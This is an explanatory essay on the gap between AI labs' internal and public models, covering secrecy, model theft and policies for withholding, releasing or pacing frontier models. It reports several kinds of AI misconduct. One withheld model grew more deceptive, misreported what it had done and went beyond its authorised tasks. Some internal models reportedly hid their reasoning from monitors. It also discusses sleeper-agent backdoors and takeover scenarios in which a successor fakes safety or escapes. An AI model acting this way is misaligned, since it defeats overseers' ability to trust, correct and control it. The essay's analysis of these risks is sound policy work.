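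Published results show rivals what is possible, even when they don't include the method. In August 2025, Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public would not get it for months. Companies can keep announcing results like this after they stop releasing models. Pachocki's remark about overlooked ideas suggests that even a small hint could help a rival.

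Large purchases of computing power are hard to hide, so a company that kept buying chips but stopped releasing products would make its competitors suspicious. But chip purchases reveal little about how efficiently the company uses its chips. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity, quoted by thezvi, thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently.

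Theft could give a rival the internal model itself. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country trying to reach the frontier has to steal models before release, because a thief who waits for the public version is months behind. In 2023, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Theft becomes more attractive if the leader stops releasing models, because rivals have fewer other ways to learn about them.

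### How far behind are the followers?

Most measurements of the gap between developers compare open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures hacking ability and gives a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

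Two other estimates fall in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer figure, from October, for cybersecurity.

| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Closed equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | Average of the best since January 2026 | Frontier models | 4 months |
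| yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Frontier at an earlier date | 6–7 months |

AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. If a model stalls partway, the result doesn't show whether it lacks a hacking skill or can't sustain such a long task.

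These lags are also backward-looking. yaroslavvb takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 was already on sale with a score of 60. Nobody could know in June how long an open model would take to reach 60. AISI similarly warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

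The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn four months into nearly eight, but the full correction probably doesn't apply to Epoch AI's figure, because its index already includes WeirdML, one of the private tests. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

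The leader's closest competitors are other American companies with closed models. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the lead among the best of these companies at no more than two months. The open-weight figures therefore describe the followers, particularly in China, better than they describe the race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The unreleased part of the gap

These figures compare released models, so they leave out whatever the leader is using internally. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table, 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), the best closed model then on sale. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4 and must already have existed on the 20th. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 7.8 points behind a model OpenAI already had, a gap about a quarter larger than the visible one. Anthropic's staff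 had also been using Mythos Preview for eight weeks by then, but its position on Epoch's scale is too uncertain to include.

If the leaders stopped releasing models, their rivals would seem to catch up. Suppose the American companies had released nothing after GPT-5.5 Pro, while Moonshot improved by 15 points a year. Moonshot would have matched the best publicly available American model about six months later, and the measured lag would have been zero, even if the Americans' internal models were further ahead than before.

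### Microsoft's comparison with OpenAI

After Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining figures in November, Microsoft announced a score for its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the model had a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn it into a product. The scores can be compared directly, which is rare between developers, because OpenAI had let Microsoft use the test and both companies split text into the same tokens.

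Microsoft looks roughly level in pretraining with GPT-5.6 Sol, which became public in July. But OpenAI's internal mathematics model had a log-perplexity of about 0.76. It typically assigns the correct token a probability of 47%, compared with 44% for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, and over 100 tokens that difference makes the correct text several hundred times as probable. The gap in log-perplexity between MAI-2 Base and the mathematics model is about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and MAI-2 Base.

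The dates also put OpenAI ahead. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft pretrained the model on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days between August and September, so pretraining could not have finished before 7 September. OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof by then, presumably from the 0.76 model. Microsoft was still working on the later stages of training in mid-October.

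However, Microsoft has closer ties to OpenAI than an ordinary rival does. It owns shares in OpenAI, is its main cloud partner, and has a licence to its models and products until 2032. Extra code in Microsoft's training data could also have narrowed the gap, since the test consists of OpenAI's code.

Other developers can't make the comparison so easily. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test "a special case". Developers that cut text differently would need a measure such as bits per byte, which he suggested for future comparisons. It divides a model's total prediction error by the length of the text, instead of by the number of tokens:

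bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

This would also remove any distortion that changing tokenizers caused in OpenAI's chart. Developers would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

### Should developers keep secrets from each other?

In November, Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, partly to avoid helping other developers go faster. OpenAI published its own figures that month. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

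thezvi wants Anthropic to publish its own log-perplexity scores. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains them. One argument for publication is that OpenAI's decision shows such figures can't be very sensitive. That is a good argument for the scores, which reveal how good a model is but little about how to build it. It has less force for the causes of Anthropic's speed-up, which OpenAI's essay hardly discussed for its own models. Even a bare score can help a competitor, though. A company that had cut back on pretraining could see from OpenAI's chart that pretraining was paying off again.

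Anthropic may also have had legal reasons for silence. thezvi points out that after its share sale the company was in a quiet period until 14 December, which limited what it could say publicly. Publishing an important figure might also have led investors to ask why it was missing from the sale documents.

Some people worry that disclosure would help reckless developers catch up with careful ones, which probably guard their secrets better and so would lose more if everyone had to publish. But companies might also invest less in new methods if they knew they would soon have to share them, which could slow the whole field. Both effects depend on publishing methods. If a rule covered only capability scores and the pace of progress, rivals would have much less to copy, and the public would still learn how far ahead the internal models were.

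### The Manhattan Project comparison

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy is better at keeping information from the public at home than from foreign governments, and uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a comparison. Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the design, while most members of Congress funded the project without knowing what it was for. By the time the American public learned of the bomb, when the United States used it, the Soviet Union had known about it for years. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

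A stolen AI model could be useful sooner than the stolen bomb designs were. The Soviet Union needed years to build the industry to make a bomb from them, but anyone with a model's weights and enough suitable chips can run the model almost immediately. The stolen copy would fall behind as the leading developer improved its models, so a thief would have to keep stealing to keep up. A model that could do AI research might reduce that need by helping to build its own successors. This is why Delaney and Acharya worry particularly about China stealing a model that can automate research.

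The public is better informed about AI than it was about the atomic bomb. It can use models only months behind the best internal ones and read METR's findings. Foreign governments can read those findings too, so secrecy hides more from the public than from those governments only if they also get inside information.

There is little public evidence that foreign states have obtained frontier models. The break-in at OpenAI and the leak at xAI show that outsiders can get in, but neither shows that a foreign state has taken a model. If Chinese companies regularly received stolen American models, their releases would probably be less than four to seven months behind. But a government could keep a stolen model for its own use, and its companies' releases would then show no sign of the theft. Kokotajlo's claim is plausible for a state with good spies.

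### Chinese developers' internal models

Chinese companies may be holding back models of their own, so their releases don't reveal how far behind the Americans they really are. The distance between two developers' internal models depends on how long each waits before release:

internal lag = lag between released models + leader's release lag − rival's release lag

If a rival's released models trail the leader's by four months, and the leader waits fifteen weeks to release a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the rival's actual lag depends on how long it waits to release its own. If it releases immediately, it is about seven and a half months behind. If it also waits fifteen weeks, the two delays cancel out and it is four months behind. If it waits seven and a half months, it is level with the leader, although its public models appear four months behind.

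Nothing published so far shows which of these cases best fits DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, the developer of GLM. The four companies that gave METR access to their internal models for its spring review were all American. Even a Chinese company's best public model may not be open-weight, since Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. A jump could therefore also surprise American officials who judge China's progress by its open-weight releases.

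## The dispute over withholding models from release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and Codex in October. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

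Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that falls short of that bar can still be useful to OpenAI's own staff. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that on 18 November OpenAI said the release was delayed while it brought the model up to its safety standards, so work on the model seems to have continued.

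Six days later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills cites more than two dozen sources but names none of them, so readers can't judge how senior they are or how widespread these views are.

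OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of a model, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic had at least one strong model that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using the model, called Model 2, heavily in August for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains.

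The proposals for handling such models differ in how they affect the gap between a lab's internal and public models. If capabilities advance 15 ECI points a year and public release lags by four months, that gap is 5 points.

### Release early, or delay internal use too

AI Futures Notes opposes delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Its main concern is an AI takeover, either by a system with goals nobody intended or by one serving a small group of people. It describes the danger as a two-step loop in which a company uses an AI internally to build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it internally and the loop repeats.

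A test just before release would come before the takeover, but after the AI that did the research had shaped its successor's goals. A misaligned successor might pretend to be safe or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it. It might be so useful that the company releases it anyway to keep up with competitors. It could also escape, or someone could steal it and release it. In AI 2027, Agent-4 builds the misaligned Agent-5 more than two years before humanity dies in 2030, so a safety test in 2030 would have been far too late.

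This is a good argument against relying on release tests, but it does not by itself show that early release helps. In favor of early release, AI Futures Notes argues that people who can use the strongest models will understand them better and react sooner. Release also spreads power more widely and gives outside researchers better tools for safety work. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives mixed support to the first of these points. It alarmed people about a model they could not use, so release is not the only way to inform them, but they learned of the model only because it attacked another company.

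One reader of the essay objected that an AI takeover from inside a company is a much greater risk than one after a release. AI Futures Notes accepts that this is possible but argues that an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside. If the reader is right, early release does less to prevent a takeover, and the case for delaying internal use becomes stronger.

The essay recommends that companies release models that can automate AI research before using them for that research. The models would then do their first work in settings where less is at stake. The essay counts it as a real drawback of this approach that a company might learn more about a model's alignment by using it internally first. It adds that a model too dangerous to release or use internally may be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

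The essay gives the same warning about laws that attach safety duties to release, including SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and about proposals to make developers liable for substantial harm. Internal use does not directly harm outsiders, so liability might delay releases but not internal use. Delaying release could still be a useful first step towards delaying internal use, but according to AI Futures Notes, people who support it for that reason should say so.

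If prompt release cut the lag from four months to one:

gap = 15 × 1/12 ≈ 1.3 points

### Withhold to limit misuse

Anthropic's fifteen-week delay with Mythos Preview is an example of the opposing case. An Anthropic official quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) said the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available. Anthropic intended to try new safeguards on its weaker Opus models and eventually offer models of Mythos's class to everyone.

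Delaney and Acharya call the time between internal discovery and public release a possible "adaptation buffer". Cybersecurity firms could use an unreleased model to find and repair flaws before attackers get a model that can exploit them. The buffer ends when anyone else releases an equivalent model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, withholding a model for a year would protect software for only about half the year.

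AI Futures Notes concedes that withholding the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It adds that the best policy against misuse might even be to keep the public's models well behind for years, so that defenders always have the better model. But this would cost companies a lot of revenue and require discipline. If a much stronger model then reached the public anyway, people would be less prepared for it than if they had seen the improvements one at a time.

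The essay also concedes that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks. This makes misuse more serious but a head start less valuable, because vaccinating a population takes longer than patching software. The essay suggests that refusals may work better in biology, because a company can block dangerous requests without depriving defenders of much, whereas in cybersecurity attackers and defenders may ask for the same thing. The biological risk may therefore justify strict safeguards on a public model rather than withholding it, provided the safeguards are hard to get around.

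AI Futures Notes calls helping rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, because it speeds the arrival of more dangerous systems and shrinks the leader's lead, but guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this. Companies could release a model but block customers from using it for frontier AI research, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. The developer's staff can still use the model for that research, so the block preserves the part of the gap between the lab and outsiders that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

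According to the essay, delaying release helps against misuse over weeks or months, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. Much depends on whether the worst weapons come from models like today's or from technologies that superintelligent systems invent later. In the second case, specific defences prepared now matter less than how well society handles the transition as a whole.

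If withholding doubled the lag to eight months:

gap = 15 × 8/12 = 10 points

Supporters would see much of this gap as an advantage for defenders, but the company can also spend those eight months using the model to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies across the industry could withhold new capabilities from the public.

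### Gradual release and access for partners

OpenAI used to make the best-known case for releasing models early and often. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. He also argued that releasing weaker systems first would let OpenAI learn from its mistakes while they were small, instead of having one chance to get a very powerful system right. The company had tried a cautious version of this approach in 2019, when it withheld the full GPT-2 model over fears of misuse and released progressively larger versions over nine months.

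Altman's argument is mainly about the size of each jump between releases, not how long a company holds models back. A company could release a small improvement every month and still have internal models a year ahead of those its customers use, so society would adapt smoothly to technology the company had already surpassed.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra fits that exception. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, some people now favour a compromise in which labs keep their strongest systems in-house and give customers limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

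Access for selected partners provides some of the benefits Altman described. A partner that maintains an operating system can repair it, which makes everyone who uses it safer. Safety researchers and officials could learn a lot from similar access. But a teacher or a small business can't adapt to a model that only partners have tried, and voters have to take the developer's word for what it can do. AI Futures Notes also describes a full release as valuable for finding out a model's true capabilities.

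Partner access therefore defends well against a known threat but prepares society poorly for changes nobody has foreseen. It also doesn't shorten the public's lag. At 15 points of progress a year, the partners' lag of six weeks before the Mythos Preview partner programme amounted to 1.7 points, while the public's lag amounted to 4.3.

### Slow development itself

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet,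 a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models misbehave in informative ways, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

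The Anthropic co-founder's plan had three parts: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later an attempt at global coordination. Evaluators come first because without them nobody can verify that a company is keeping to an agreed pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

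On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or deploying it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block a training run or an internal use as well as a release. This answers much of AI Futures Notes' complaint, because such a regulator could stop a company from using a model it was not allowed to sell.

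The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. If a company released the model during the wait, the public would have it before it helped develop its successors, which is the order AI Futures Notes prefers. To do that within 90 days, a company would have to move faster than Anthropic, which took fifteen weeks to release Mythos Preview.

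Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once full self-improvement begins, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the level he fears, and six 14-day waits add up to only twelve weeks.

Even twelve weeks is too generous an estimate of the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one:

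delay = wait × (1 − 1/s)

| Wait for each model | Delay if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast | Total for six models, each doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 6 months |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 9 months |

A waiting period slows a company most when a new model is a large leap over the last one. If each model is only slightly better at research than its predecessor, the wait hardly slows the company, even if the models have improved greatly in total. The wait would still allow time to study a new model before that model influenced the next one, but Amodei's extra year or two would have to come mostly from other measures.

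Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse. If progress otherwise continues at a steady rate, the gap between the company's internal and public models will grow once the release pause lasts longer than the training delay.

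Pachocki's essay for OpenAI proposes common limits on development. Companies would agree on a limit based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to exceed it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. Once companies reached that milestone, they would agree on the next limit. He also wants shared rules for testing a model by the time anyone uses it, rather than by the time it goes on sale.

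He doesn't suggest a value for the first limit. A limit on log-perplexity alone would be easy to work around, because the measure misses improvements made after pretraining. So the other measurements would have to cover what the finished model can do, including how much it speeds up AI research.

Amodei rejects a complete stop. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the concern about authoritarian states would not apply if everyone paused, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want that. Häggström thinks AI development should stop, and compares it to driving towards a cliff in thick fog. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

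If companies halved the pace of progress and kept the four-month lag:

gap = 7.5 × 4/12 = 2.5 points

Labs could then double the lag to allow more safety testing, and the gap would still be 5 points. If they stopped improving their internal models, the public would catch up as soon as the labs released the ones they had.

### Keep models inside, but guard and test them

Delaney and Acharya assume that companies will keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and focus on making that less dangerous. They use a security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 1 deters amateur hackers and level 5 withstands the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. Level 5 would require protection comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

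They doubt that companies will pay for this unprompted. Isolated networks are expensive, slow down research and put off talented staff. Some improvements, such as fixing flaws in widely used free software, help every developer, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A company also can't build good security quickly once a theft has shown the need for it.

An intruder might sabotage a model instead of stealing it. In 2024, researchers created "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests but misbehave when they encounter a particular trigger. If a company used such a model to train others, the flaw could spread through every later generation. A company has to protect the whole training process, because testing the finished model may not reveal the damage.

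Delaney and Acharya want the American government to require more information about internal models and security plans. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs voluntary tests before models are released, and they would extend these to earlier stages of development. The government could also share intelligence about attackers, and key staff might need security clearances. They point out that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens have to follow safety rules even if they sell nothing, and argue that the same principle should apply to AI companies. OpenAI has separately adopted a system called Control Room, which Inc. Russia says lets the company track and quickly stop the computing jobs its models run internally.

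These measures leave both the pace and the lag roughly as they are:

gap = 15 × 4/12 = 5 points

Officials would know more about those 5 points, but the public might not. Strict security could narrow the gap slightly by slowing research, but never releasing the strongest models would make it much wider.

The plan also relies on tests that can catch a misaligned model before it gets access to the company's code and training systems. Mills's sources say that some of the most advanced internal models already hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. If so, a test before internal use may be no more reliable than a test before release, and a model that passed by deception would be working where it could most influence its successors.
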